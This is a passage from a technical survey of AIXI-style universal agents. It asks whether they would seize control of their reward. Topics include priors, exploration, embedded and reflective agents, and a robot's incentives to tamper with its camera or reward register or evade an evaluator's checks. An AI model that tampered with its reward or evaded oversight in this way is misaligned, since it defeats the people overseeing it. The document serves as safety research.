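| 0 bits | 1 to 1 | 2,500 | Yes |
| 10 bits | 1 to 1,024 | 4.9 | Yes |
| 13 bits | 1 to 8,192 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 14 bits | 1 to 16,384 | 0.31 | No |
| 20 bits | 1 to 1,048,576 | 0.005 | No |

Each doubling of the remaining time raises the limit by about one bit. With 10 million steps left, the agent would test a hypothesis that was up to 23 bits longer. In Cohen's example of the opposite extreme, one hypothesis is a billion times as likely as the other and the agent cares about only five more rewards, so the test could gain at most about five billionths of a reward. Even with a long horizon, a hypothesis as improbable as the one about the chess computer wouldn't be worth testing. The agent would need about 10<sup>30</sup> steps left to justify testing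 a hypothesis that was only 100 bits longer.

The relevant probability is the combined weight of all the hypotheses under which the paper would work. Eight proximal hypotheses, each 13 bits longer than the distal one, together have the same weight as one that is 10 bits longer. The camera, the wire and the memory each provide several proximal hypotheses, so counting only the shortest proximal program underestimates the probability.

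A realistic distal hypothesis would also allow for glitches, so one surprising reward wouldn't refute it. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to a reward of 1 when the box shows 0.5. A successful test then raises the odds of the proximal hypothesis from 1:1,024 to about 1:10. The agent now expects to gain about 445 from a second test, so it tries again. A second success makes the proximal hypothesis about ten times as likely as the distal one.

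The calculation depends on AIXI losing little reward by running the test. An evaluator who watches the camera and punishes tampering would increase that loss, and under some priors AIXI expects to lose so much that it never runs the test. Cohen thinks a test with a small expected loss will usually exist. To show otherwise, one would have to rule out every experiment that a very capable agent could think of, and he doubts that human operators could block them all.

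Cohen also argues that an agent is unlikely to start with a very strong bias against the proximal hypothesis. People would call it dogmatic to dismiss a reasonable idea without evidence, and an agent that did so here would probably do so elsewhere, making it less competent in general. For very advanced agents whose makers take no precautions, his deliberately optimistic estimates are a 25% chance that at least 35% of them would have such a bias and a 3% chance that at least 90% would. This argument about competence is weaker for AIXI than for an agent that its makers selected for performance, because AIXI's bias comes directly from program lengths, whatever the effect on its success.

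Designers could try to create the bias through training. A Hear This Idea interviewer suggested putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen imagined the trainers pressing a button to mark them. The distal hypothesis would stay the same, but the proximal one would become slightly longer, since reward would now equal what the camera records only when nobody is pressing the button. If the exception took 5 bits to describe, it would reduce the hypothesis's weight by a factor of 32. Cohen thought that many such complications might make the proximal hypothesis too improbable to consider, and he wanted researchers to investigate this. An agent that still found the longer hypothesis worth testing would have to control both the camera and the button.

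### The choice of universal machine

All these bit counts depend on the universal machine that runs the programs. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai finds it confusing that a formal version of Ockham's razor has this free parameter, and asks whether it makes complexity subjective. Changing the machine can change K by the length of an interpreter, which could be hundreds of bits. In the example above, a one-bit difference, from 13 to 14, changed the agent's decision. One machine might have a short instruction for the number on the box and another for the contents of a register, so two AIXIs built on them could start with opposite beliefs about where their reward comes from.

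A common reply is that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run, because priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. The usual answer to another complaint, that the prior is uncomputable, is that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that relying on these approximations undermines the appeal to convergence.

Even if convergence were guaranteed, it would not settle questions about reward. It concerns predictions of the data that actually arrive, and without tampering or accidents those data fit both hypotheses. Two AIXIs with different machines could therefore agree about the reward for every task they perform and still disagree about what a slip of paper would do, as long as neither tries it.

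A designer might use this freedom to choose a machine that makes the distal hypothesis very short, but the machine would need a precise built-in definition of what the designer cares about. Writing that definition would mean solving much of the problem that rewards were supposed to avoid. Cohen and colleagues instead use a prior that penalizes hypotheses for the memory they use.

### Hypotheses that contain manipulators

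Christiano has argued since 2016 that the Solomonoff prior may be "malign", because some of its most influential hypotheses could contain intelligent beings who manipulate its predictions. If he is right, AIXI also has to consider the explanation that someone in a simulated universe chooses its rewards. This explanation, too, could fit the whole history and differ from the others only in what it predicts next.

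Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument. A short program can simulate a simple universe for a very long time. Intelligent life may evolve there and take control of much of that universe. The program also needs an output rule, which reads its predictions from some feature of the simulation, such as the state of one cell. If the inhabitants guess that someone uses programs like theirs to make decisions, they could make the likely output locations show the same data that the decision-maker receives, so that their program keeps its weight. At an important moment, they would change the output to influence the decision. For AIXI, this could mean a false prediction that a certain action will bring an enormous reward.

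Christiano thinks that such a program could be shorter than an honest one because the honest one needs many bits to point to a particular camera. The people who built the camera knew nothing about the output rule, whereas the inhabitants would deliberately cause events that a simple rule is likely to pick out, such as ones with unusually high energy. If only 1% of such civilizations did this, their rarity would add only about 7 bits.

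In the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen objects that the inhabitants cannot discover the output rule, because nothing in their universe depends on it. He imagines a simple machine with 80 places where an output instruction could go and three possible instructions for each. That makes about 10<sup>38</sup> combinations, and however intelligent the inhabitants are, they can only guess. Christiano answers that rules this simple would never reproduce the data from a camera. Any program that predicts such data needs much more machinery, and he thinks far more of the possible additions would read from something a civilization can control than from a particular camera. The inhabitants could also target many possible rules at once.

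*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* also objects that the inhabitants live in a computable universe, so they can't compute the Solomonoff prior or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. They could study practical approximations, but these would probably favor fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe is extremely slow, so the inhabitants would have little influence over them. There may therefore be no prior that the inhabitants can both predict and influence. One reply in the comments is that manipulation doesn't require a perfect simulation. An expert who advises a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without simulating the government.

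Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument and now takes it more seriously because of the Cartesian boundary. Solomonoff's method doesn't include the assumption that a computer inside the world is running it, so its prior gives a low probability to the data coming from a robot's sensors and not from a dust cloud. Simulators who care only about decision-makers would explain why the data come from a robot's sensors. But their universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enough computing power for many simulations, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. Wyeth also expects the simulation hypothesis to lose weight as important moments pass without interference. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

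## Whether AIXI would ever try to tamper

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agent had already explored enough to believe in the delusion box. AIXI might never explore that much. It explores only when it expects the information to increase its reward, and its prior includes hypotheses in which an untried action leads to disaster. AIXI can't refute those hypotheses without taking the action.

### When AIXI stops exploring

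Hutter conjectured that AIXI would learn to act optimally in every computable environment, at least on average over time. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key idea of his proof is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a short version of the proof. It measures value as a weighted average of future rewards, between 0 and 1. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the only alternative is a detour that gives no reward. The detour gets longer over time, so starting it at step t has a value of at most 1/t. Now suppose AIXI kept taking the detour forever. AIXI learns to predict the value of what it actually does, so its estimate for the detour would sink toward zero. But the weight AIXI gives this environment can't fall, because the environment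 is deterministic and its predictions are always correct. If that weight is 1%, AIXI values the rewarding action at 0.005 or more. Once its estimate for the detour drops below 0.005, AIXI has no reason to start it, which contradicts the assumption that it keeps doing so.

Suppose a second environment is identical until AIXI has made its last detour, after which the neglected action leads to the maximum reward. AIXI never discovers this, so it collects 0.5 per step forever when it could collect 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

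The house robot could be in this position if it has tried the cover over its reward register several times, always found it locked, and given up. If an engineer later leaves the cover unlocked, the robot may never check again. But the proof relies on the change being invisible. A robot whose camera showed the cover hanging open would have new evidence and might well go back. Orseau's theorem also establishes only that, for any given prior, some environment defeats it, so it doesn't prove that AIXI would stop exploring in ours.

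### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's agent explores for a while and then stops. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* constructs a prior under which AIXI may never explore at all. Take any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ. Let ν be an environment that produces the same percepts as ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever after the first departure. The new mixture is

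$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This mixture still counts as universal. After rescaling, ν has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has the rest. With ε = 0.01, AIXI is about 99% sure that disobeying π means permanent zero reward, which Leike and Hutter call "hell".

Experience can't weaken this belief while AIXI follows the policy π, because ν and ξ then predict the same percepts. Departing from π is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so AIXI values it at ε/(1 + ε) or less. This proves the theorem that the action π recommends is AIXI's only optimal action as long as ξ gives π a value above ε.

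Let π be the policy of cleaning the kitchen and leaving the equipment alone. Following π earns the house robot one reward an hour, or about 0.017 per minute. With ε = 0.01, departing from π is worth at most 0.0099, so the robot cleans and never touches its register. With ε = 0.1, departing could be worth up to 0.091, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will leave the register alone. The evaluator could also undo the guarantee by accident. If she punished sloppy work by withholding rewards for long enough, the robot would come to expect almost no reward from cleaning and would have little to lose by disobeying.

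The threat of hell also fails to deter an agent with a very short horizon, such as one that cares only about the next reward, but that agent would ignore any tampering that raises only later rewards too.

### How much fear deters a test

A much weaker belief than the dogmatic prior can be enough. In the magic box example, AIXI had 10,000 steps left at 0.5 each and found it worth giving up 0.5 to try the slip of paper, even at odds of 1 to 1,024 that it would work. Now give a weight q to the hypothesis that holding up paper brings a reward of 0 forever. If G is the expected gain when that hypothesis is false, AIXI runs the test only if

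$$(1-q)\,(5{,}000 + G - 0.5) > 5{,}000$$

| Weight on permanent zero reward (q) | Net gain at odds of 1 to 1,024 (G ≈ 4.9) | Net gain if the paper otherwise surely works (G = 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.9 | 4,999 |
| 0.1% | −0.6 | 4,990 |
| 10% | −496 | 4,000 |
| 60% | −2,998 | −1,000 |

An AIXI that doubts the paper gives up the test once q exceeds about 0.09%. One that is confident in the paper does not give up until q reaches about 50%. AIXI can become confident without tampering, through an accident like the fly on the camera lens. It learns nothing from such an accident about what would follow a deliberate attempt, so q does not change. With q at 10%, AIXI would leave the camera alone before the accident and cover it afterwards.

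The history therefore matters as much as the prior. AIXI also doesn't have to explore for itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that a Bayesian agent can learn enough from a history that a more exploratory policy produced. Engineers who steered the robot through equipment tests during its training might teach it things it would never have risked finding out on its own.

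### Are such priors contrived?

The claim that AIXI seizes its reward is true for some universal machines and some histories, and false for others. The theorem covers tampering as well as caution, because π can be any computable policy. On a different machine, π could be a plan to take over the register, and AIXI would start on it at once because it would expect a worse outcome otherwise. A reply in the discussion under *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* makes the general point that almost all policies are Bayes-optimal for some universal prior.

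One objection is that nobody would choose a machine with a built-in threat of hell. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they find it hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require that the chosen machine and some trusted reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. The dogmatic machine can simulate the ordinary machine with only about 7 extra bits when ε = 0.01. Simulating the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one needs a longer program, because the program must describe π. But someone still has to choose the reference machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by ranking machines according to how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable ranking exists. A commenter on *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* settles for a "fuzzy domain" of good universal priors.

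Even if we accept that and rule out the extreme cases, the table still gives reason for doubt, because a weight of 0.1% is not unusual. An ordinary simplicity prior gives roughly that much to a hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival, and "paper in front of the camera brings zero forever" may not be much longer than "paper in front of the camera brings one". When the honest reward is 0.5, AIXI would gain as much per step from success as it would lose in hell, so the decision depends mostly on which hypothesis is more probable. AIXI's knowledge of cameras makes success more probable, but its knowledge of people, who may cut off its rewards for good if they catch it, favors caution. Nobody has shown which consideration is stronger under a reasonable prior.

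### Agents that have to explore

AIXI explores too little, and researchers have fixed this by making the agent explore even when doing so doesn't increase its expected reward. The usual standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires the gap between the agent's value and the best value attainable from its current position to shrink to zero in the long run.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied Thompson sampling in general environments. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to the hypothesis's current weight, and acts as if it were true for one effective horizon, the stretch of future that carries nearly all of the agent's discounted reward. Then it draws again. If the hypothesis that the paper works has odds of 1 to 1,024, an agent that makes 5,000 draws has a better than 99% chance of acting on it at least once. A 99% belief in hell would lower the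 rate to about one draw in 100,000, but the rate wouldn't fall any further while the agent obeys.

BayesExp and Inq explore by seeking information, as the knowledge-seeking agent KL-KSA does. BayesExp starts a burst of exploration whenever the expected information gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold. Inq, the subject of *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from bursts of various lengths. Optimistic agents instead act on the most favorable hypothesis they haven't ruled out. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines the most recent design, AIQI, which uses no model of the environment. AIQI predicts its future reward for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it acts at random at a fixed rate.

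| Agent | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Expected shortfall shrinks to zero | None on the discount |
| BayesExp | Shortfall averaged over time shrinks to zero | Horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Inq | Shortfall itself shrinks to zero | Horizon stays bounded |
| Optimism | Shortfall averaged over time shrinks to zero | A restricted class of environments |
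| AIQI | Shortfall eventually stays below a chosen level | Its hypotheses include a correct predictor of its own rewards |

All of them also need the true environment to be among those the guarantee covers.

The conditions on the horizon exist because some discoveries take a long run of unrewarded steps. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives nothing, until a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1. Overwriting the house robot's register is similar, since it takes 1,000 unrewarded minutes. An agent has to keep making such attempts forever, because any of them might unlock the higher reward. If its horizon grows in proportion to its age, each attempt takes up a fixed share of its life so far, and its average reward never recovers. The same example shows that no deterministic policy can guarantee a final shortfall below 1/4,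 which is why Inq and AIQI act partly at random.

These guarantees also give no useful deadline. An AIQI agent with two actions and a 10% exploration rate takes any particular unfavored action with probability 0.05. If a trick took ten such actions in a row, the chance of hitting on it from a given starting point would be about one in 10 trillion. Inq isn't computable, and no computable agent can meet its standard in every computable environment, because an environment can compute the agent's next move and reward a different one.

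Exploration also reduces reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a row of slot machines in which one machine is known to give a reward of 0.99. Of the 100 others, one gives 1 and the rest give nothing. Over 100 steps, a Bayesian agent stays with the known machine and loses 1, while Thompson sampling searches for the perfect machine and loses about 50. In the *AIXIjs* maze, not one of 50 runs of Thompson sampling found the reward dispenser in the first 50 steps, and it started far more slowly than an agent modeled on AIXI. So an agent that is sure to discover tampering violates the original argument's premise that the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward.

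### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. Any rule it follows will do badly in at least one version of this world, and it cannot try again. Thompson sampling keeps its average loss near zero only if its discount function meets certain conditions and the the effects of earlier mistakes fade with time. Those effects do not fade for a robot that short-circuits its own processor while reaching for the reward register, because it cannot recover.

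Asymptotic optimality doesn't capture this danger because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current situation. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* acknowledges that an agent that destroys itself in the first step and receives 0 reward from then on fully meets this standard.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove the stronger result that, for any event the history could record, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either make it happen or reach a point after which it never again has a recognizable opportunity to cause it. The agent can't rule out that any given course of action would lead to a great reward, so it has to keep trying them all, and anything with a fixed positive chance of happening at each attempt eventually happens.

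The theorem implies that the robot is certain to overwrite its register eventually, unless it permanently loses the opportunity. The theorem applies equally to the robot's destruction, which may happen first.

The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. A perfect seizure of the reward would violate this assumption. However, Cohen and colleagues note that even without the assumption, the result holds for all the strongly or weakly asymptotically optimal agents then known.

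BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Cohen and colleagues would rather leave exploration to a human mentor. The discussion of their paper includes blunter advice against an agent exploring for itself, on the grounds that "exploration isn't safe."

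## Universal agents placed inside their world

Every agent discussed so far computes its actions outside the world it acts in, whereas a real robot's processor is part of its world. Since 2012, several research groups have redesigned AIXI to account for this. If the argument about reward seizure depended on the Cartesian boundary between agent and world, it should fail for the redesigned agents.

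Most of the theorems about these agents concern learning and self-reference, not whether an agent would seize control of its reward. The answer to that question must therefore be inferred from each agent's definition, mainly from where the definition places the reward.

### An agent that runs on its environment

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removed the boundary between agent and environment most completely. It started from the setting of their earlier comparison between reward maximizers and survival agents, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code but an outside computer runs that code. It then gave the environment access to the agent's memory as well, and finally dropped the outside computer, so that the environment runs the agent and determines how much computation it gets.

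Actions and percepts disappear from the formula. What remains is a block of memory with contents π<sub>t</sub> at time t, a model ρ of how the world changes those contents, a utility function u, and a weight γ<sub>t</sub> for each step:

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The only choice in this formula is the starting program π<sub>1</sub>, so there is no maximum over actions. The optimal agent is the program of at most l bits with the highest value. Orseau and Ring suggest reading l as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, the environment's computation determines everything that follows, and the program may grow or lose any clear boundary with its surroundings.

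This is a definition with few accompanying results, but Orseau and Ring note a limit on reward learners whose code the environment contains. For any such agent, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no such learner can match every other agent in every environment, even in the long run.

They also sidestep a problem of self-reference, which is that an embedded agent already affects the world while it calculates the effects of its actions. Their definition ranks starting programs by how well things turn out, and the best program handles self-reference as well as its world requires. Anyone who tries to write such a program still faces the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2014) describes a model based on formal logic in which a naive self-modifying agent can put off an important task forever.

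To Wyeth and Hutter, the definition seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Orseau had already answered a similar complaint in his interview with Muehlhauser. He agreed that the framework also covers stones, but said that an artificial intelligence able to split itself across many machines has no clear boundary either, and he attributed this to the real world.

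Utility in this definition depends on the history of the memory block, not on a reward input. The block can include the whole environment, so utility can depend on anything in the world. Orseau and Ring give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as one pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns called gliders can enter the square and destroy the heart. The best starting program keeps the heart intact for the most steps on average.

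Now replace the heart with the house robot's reward register, and set the utility to 1 whenever the register holds a 1. The best starting program is then the one that keeps a 1 there longest. If a program of the permitted length has a good enough chance of taking over the register and defending it, that program scores higher than one that cleans honestly, so the best agent would seize control of its reward.

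Two earlier doubts that the agent would seize control of its reward are also weaker here. Programmers may put everything they know about the world into ρ, so the best program might not have to discover the register by exploring. ρ also covers what happens after someone destroys the processor, which AIXI could not predict. The program therefore has a reason to protect its computer, at least until something else can hold the register at 1.

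If utility is instead 1 when the kitchen is clean, the agent gains nothing by overwriting the register. Whether this agent would seize control of its reward depends on the choice of u, and removing the boundary does not by itself determine the answer.

### Worlds that contain other AIXIs

AIXI considers only computable hypotheses, so none of them can contain another AIXI, which is itself uncomputable. Giving the hypotheses more computing power doesn't solve this problem by itself. To predict programs that may run forever, Solomonoff's method needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a program will ever stop. Such an oracle works only for machines that have no halting oracle, so the predictor is always more powerful than the worlds it can predict.

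*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) instead uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. Each question names a machine M, an input and a probability p. The oracle answers as follows.

- It answers 1 if M outputs 1 with a probability above p.
- It answers 0 if M outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p.
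- Otherwise it may give either answer, possibly at random.

The randomness prevents paradoxes. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself will output 1 with a probability above 0.5, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered 1, the machine would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 0 and 1 equally often, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5. Neither of the first two rules then applies, so the random answer is allowed.

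Fallenstein and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's predictor, rebuilt with this oracle, converges to perfect predictions in every world that a machine with the oracle can generate. One such world always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor's probability for each bit settles at 0.5 in that world, which is correct.

Reflective AIXI plans with these hypotheses, so it can consider worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) describes a related kind of agent that treats other agents as an ordinary part of its environment. When reflective AIXI learns that it shares a world with others like it, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy.

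Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. A program can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, so reflective AIXI has a better computability result than anyone has proved for the original. They see its main limitation as its unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that the real world contains no reflective oracles, so real systems that predict one another will have to cope with uncertainty about mathematical facts.

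Reflective AIXI considers a larger class of hypotheses than AIXI but still maximizes the rewards in its percepts, so the seizure argument also applies to it, as do the doubts about what the agent would believe and try. The larger class could help it plan a seizure. If it set up a second agent to guard its reward, as Cohen suggested, it could predict what a guard as capable as itself would do. But it can also foresee opposition from equally capable agents.

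### The grain-of-truth problem

Reflective oracles also solved a problem in game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player assigns some probability to what the others actually do. The problem was to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who expect the others to choose from that set.

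*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing hypotheses doesn't work. If Ann adds Bob's best strategy to her hypotheses, her beliefs change, and her own best strategy may change too. Bob then has to add Ann's new strategy to his hypotheses, which may change his best strategy, and so on.

A small set of strategies can work. In one of Kalai and Lehrer's examples, two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players consider only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round and defect forever once anyone has defected. Whatever a player believes about the other's fixed round, one of these strategies is a best response.

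*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, used a much larger set, which contains everything a machine with a reflective oracle can do. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues judged that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players. They solved it and strengthened the other results.

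| Game | Players | What they prove |
|---|---|---|
| Known, and repeated forever | Bayesian | Play eventually comes close to an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than ε by switching |
| Unknown, and possibly never repeating | Thompson sampling | The probability that a player's strategy is within ε of its best response approaches 1 |

The players in the unknown game use Thompson sampling because Bayesian players like AIXI may stop exploring too early.

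Earlier theorems had seemed to rule out such a solution. One of them assumes, roughly, that for every random strategy in the set there is a deterministic one that only makes moves the random one would make fairly often. The oracle set violates this assumption because it contains strategies that use the oracle's random answers to eventually avoid every deterministic strategy in the set. The solution also requires all players to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for real players, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

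Every percept in these games still includes a reward between 0 and 1. The theorems guarantee that players will pursue this reward well, but not that they will do so honestly. Suppose that in each round the house robot either cleans or tampers, while its evaluator either trusts it or makes the effort to check.

| | Evaluator trusts | Evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cleans | Robot 0.5, evaluator 1 | Robot 0.5, evaluator 0.8 |
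| Robot tampers | Robot 1, evaluator 0 | Robot 0, evaluator 0.4 |

The robot would tamper if the evaluator always trusted it, but if she always checked, it would clean, and checking would be unnecessary. In the only equilibrium of a single round, she checks half the time and the robot tampers a third of the time. The theorem for known games implies that two Bayesian players who care almost only about the current round will eventually play roughly this way. With different payoffs the robot would never tamper, for instance if cleaning gave it more reward than tampering could.

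A permanent seizure does not fit this game, because it would end the repetition. The result for unknown games could still apply, but it compares each player with the best it can do from its current position. Both a robot that controls its register forever and one that the evaluator has permanently locked out can meet that standard.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI plans all of its future actions. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of this planning with prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has the usual mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture, ζ, over policies. It treats its own past actions as data and updates ζ on them by Bayes' rule. It then takes the action

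$$a_t=\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where Q is the reward it expects if it takes action a now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. Each choice is at least as good as what the agent had predicted of itself. The next prediction takes this improvement into account, so small improvements build up. Game-playing programs such as MuZero use a similar method, in which a network learns to predict the good moves that a search has found. In five test environments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three and equalled it in two.

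Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward under ξ converges to AIXI's. Their proof assumes that Self-AIXI is one of the policies in its own mixture. It also assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy", meaning roughly that even its worst action would not leave it much further from optimal behavior than it usually is. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a set of policies that satisfies the first assumption. They note that nobody has shown that the second holds for any combination of policies and environments.

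Reward is still part of the percept. If the theorem's assumptions hold and seizing control of the reward has a far higher value under ξ than every alternative, Self-AIXI cannot forgo it forever while it remains possible.

Before that, Self-AIXI might fail to start a plan because it doesn't expect to finish it. Suppose the house robot again has 10,000 minutes left, so overwriting its register is worth 9,000 and cleaning is worth 166. Suppose also that the robot is sure the overwrite would work. If it takes one step toward the register and then goes back to cleaning, it misses one reward and ends up with 165. The step is worth taking if the robot thinks it has more than about a 0.011% chance of finishing.

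Suppose ζ gives the policy of finishing the job a weight of 0.001%, and its other policies would take the first step by chance 1% of the time.

| Self-prediction | Chance of finishing after the first step | Value of the first step | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the step | 0.001% | 165.1 | Clean |
| Takes the step into account | 0.1% | 173.8 | Start on the register |

The second robot treats its first step as evidence that it is the kind of robot that finishes, which makes the step worth taking. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one formula in the 2023 paper leaves out this update, and they think the formula probably isn't the definition Catt and colleagues intended. Wyeth and colleagues include the update in their own definition.

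Catt and colleagues consider the self-model a safety advantage because people can analyze it separately from the agent's beliefs about the world. They add that this advantage disappears if a black-box predictor replaces the Bayesian one. Even with a Bayesian mixture, inspecting the self-model could give little warning. In the example, someone who inspected it just before the robot's first step would find a weight of 0.001% on the policy the robot was about to follow.

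### The claim that Self-AIXI seeks power

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that universal agents seek power for its own sake, not only as a means to reward. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. It is defined as the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next k actions and the history that results. An agent choosing among four doors, each leading to a different room, has 2 bits of empowerment because its choice selects one of four outcomes. An agent whose actions make no difference has 0 bits.

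Hayashi and Takahashi use a version of Self-AIXI that picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)-\lambda\,\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}$$

where π* is the optimal policy. Averaged over the actions of π*, the logarithm gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal policy and the agent's self-model. They then show that a standard approximation to empowerment, called variational empowerment, equals the true empowerment minus such divergences. As the agent learns, the divergence shrinks to zero and the approximation reaches its maximum. They conclude that AIXI maximizes empowerment.

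The action rule that Catt and colleagues gave Self-AIXI has no such term. Hayashi and Takahashi call the term an established part of the framework, but they also state that setting λ to 0 recovers the original agent. The sign of λ is also unclear, because they introduce it as positive and later treat it as negative. A positive λ would push the agent away from the optimal policy. For example, if π* gives one action a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, while ζ gives each 0.5, the better action loses 0.59λ and the worse one gains 1.61λ.

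A more basic problem with the conclusion is that a smaller divergence makes the approximation to empowerment more accurate without making the agent more empowered. The agent in the cell can learn to predict itself perfectly, which brings the divergence to zero, and still have 0 bits of empowerment. To show that an agent seeks power, one would have to show that it prefers situations with more options, and the derivation does not show this for AIXI or Self-AIXI.

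Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as primarily conceptual, and none of them concerns control of the reward channel. They also argue informally that if two regions offer the same short-term reward, an empowerment seeker will prefer the one that gives it more control, while a pure reward maximizer might be indifferent. This is plausible for an agent designed to value empowerment, which might gather resources even with no reward to protect. But AIXI also prefers the region with more options if it expects them to bring more reward later, so it has a reason to seek power without a separate drive to do so. The empowerment claim therefore adds little to the case that AIXI would seize its reward.

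### One mixture for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI has separate mixtures for itself and its environment. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyze in their paper on embeddedness failures, has a single mixture that applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole history, as if the same program had produced both the actions and the percepts. The agent's actions then become evidence about the world, so a hypothesis that predicted the robot would clean gains weight when the robot cleans.

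Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes the process that produces its actions. Its learning problem is therefore not realizable, and the usual guarantees do not apply. Wyeth and Hutter examine the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

The example uses about the simplest environment possible. The action is 0 or 1, there are no observations, and the reward is a copy of the action. Yet there is an infinite sequence of actions for which Joint AIXI's mixture never comes to reliably assign high probability to the next reward matching the action. The probability it assigns to the whole run of matching rewards falls to zero. In ordinary AIXI's mixture, this probability always stays above some positive number, because the mixture includes the correct hypothesis that the reward copies the action.

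The mixture can learn the rule if its predictions are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.60 to a matching reward and 0.01 to the opposite one, and leaves 0.39 unassigned. Rescaling raises the probability of the matching reward to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that in any deterministic environment whose percepts never end, the rescaled probability of the correct percept approaches 1, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

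Together, these results show that the original mixture fails because it keeps leaving some probability unassigned, not because it keeps predicting the wrong reward, which rescaling could not fix. An agent that interpreted this semimeasure loss as a risk of death would continue to see that risk even in a world that does nothing except copy its actions.

Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether rescaling also works in environments that involve chance, though they think it unlikely. They also don't know whether Joint AIXI would ever produce the troublesome sequence of actions, which cannot be computable. For example, if Joint AIXI chose 1 every time, its history would be an endless row of ones, which Solomonoff's method predicts very well.

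Joint AIXI's reward is part of its percept, as AIXI's is, so it has the same incentive to control that reward. The copying environment resembles a reward channel that the agent has already seized, because each action directly sets the reward. The rescaled version would learn to predict the reward for the actions it takes but, like AIXI, not necessarily for actions it never takes.

### Agents that resemble one another

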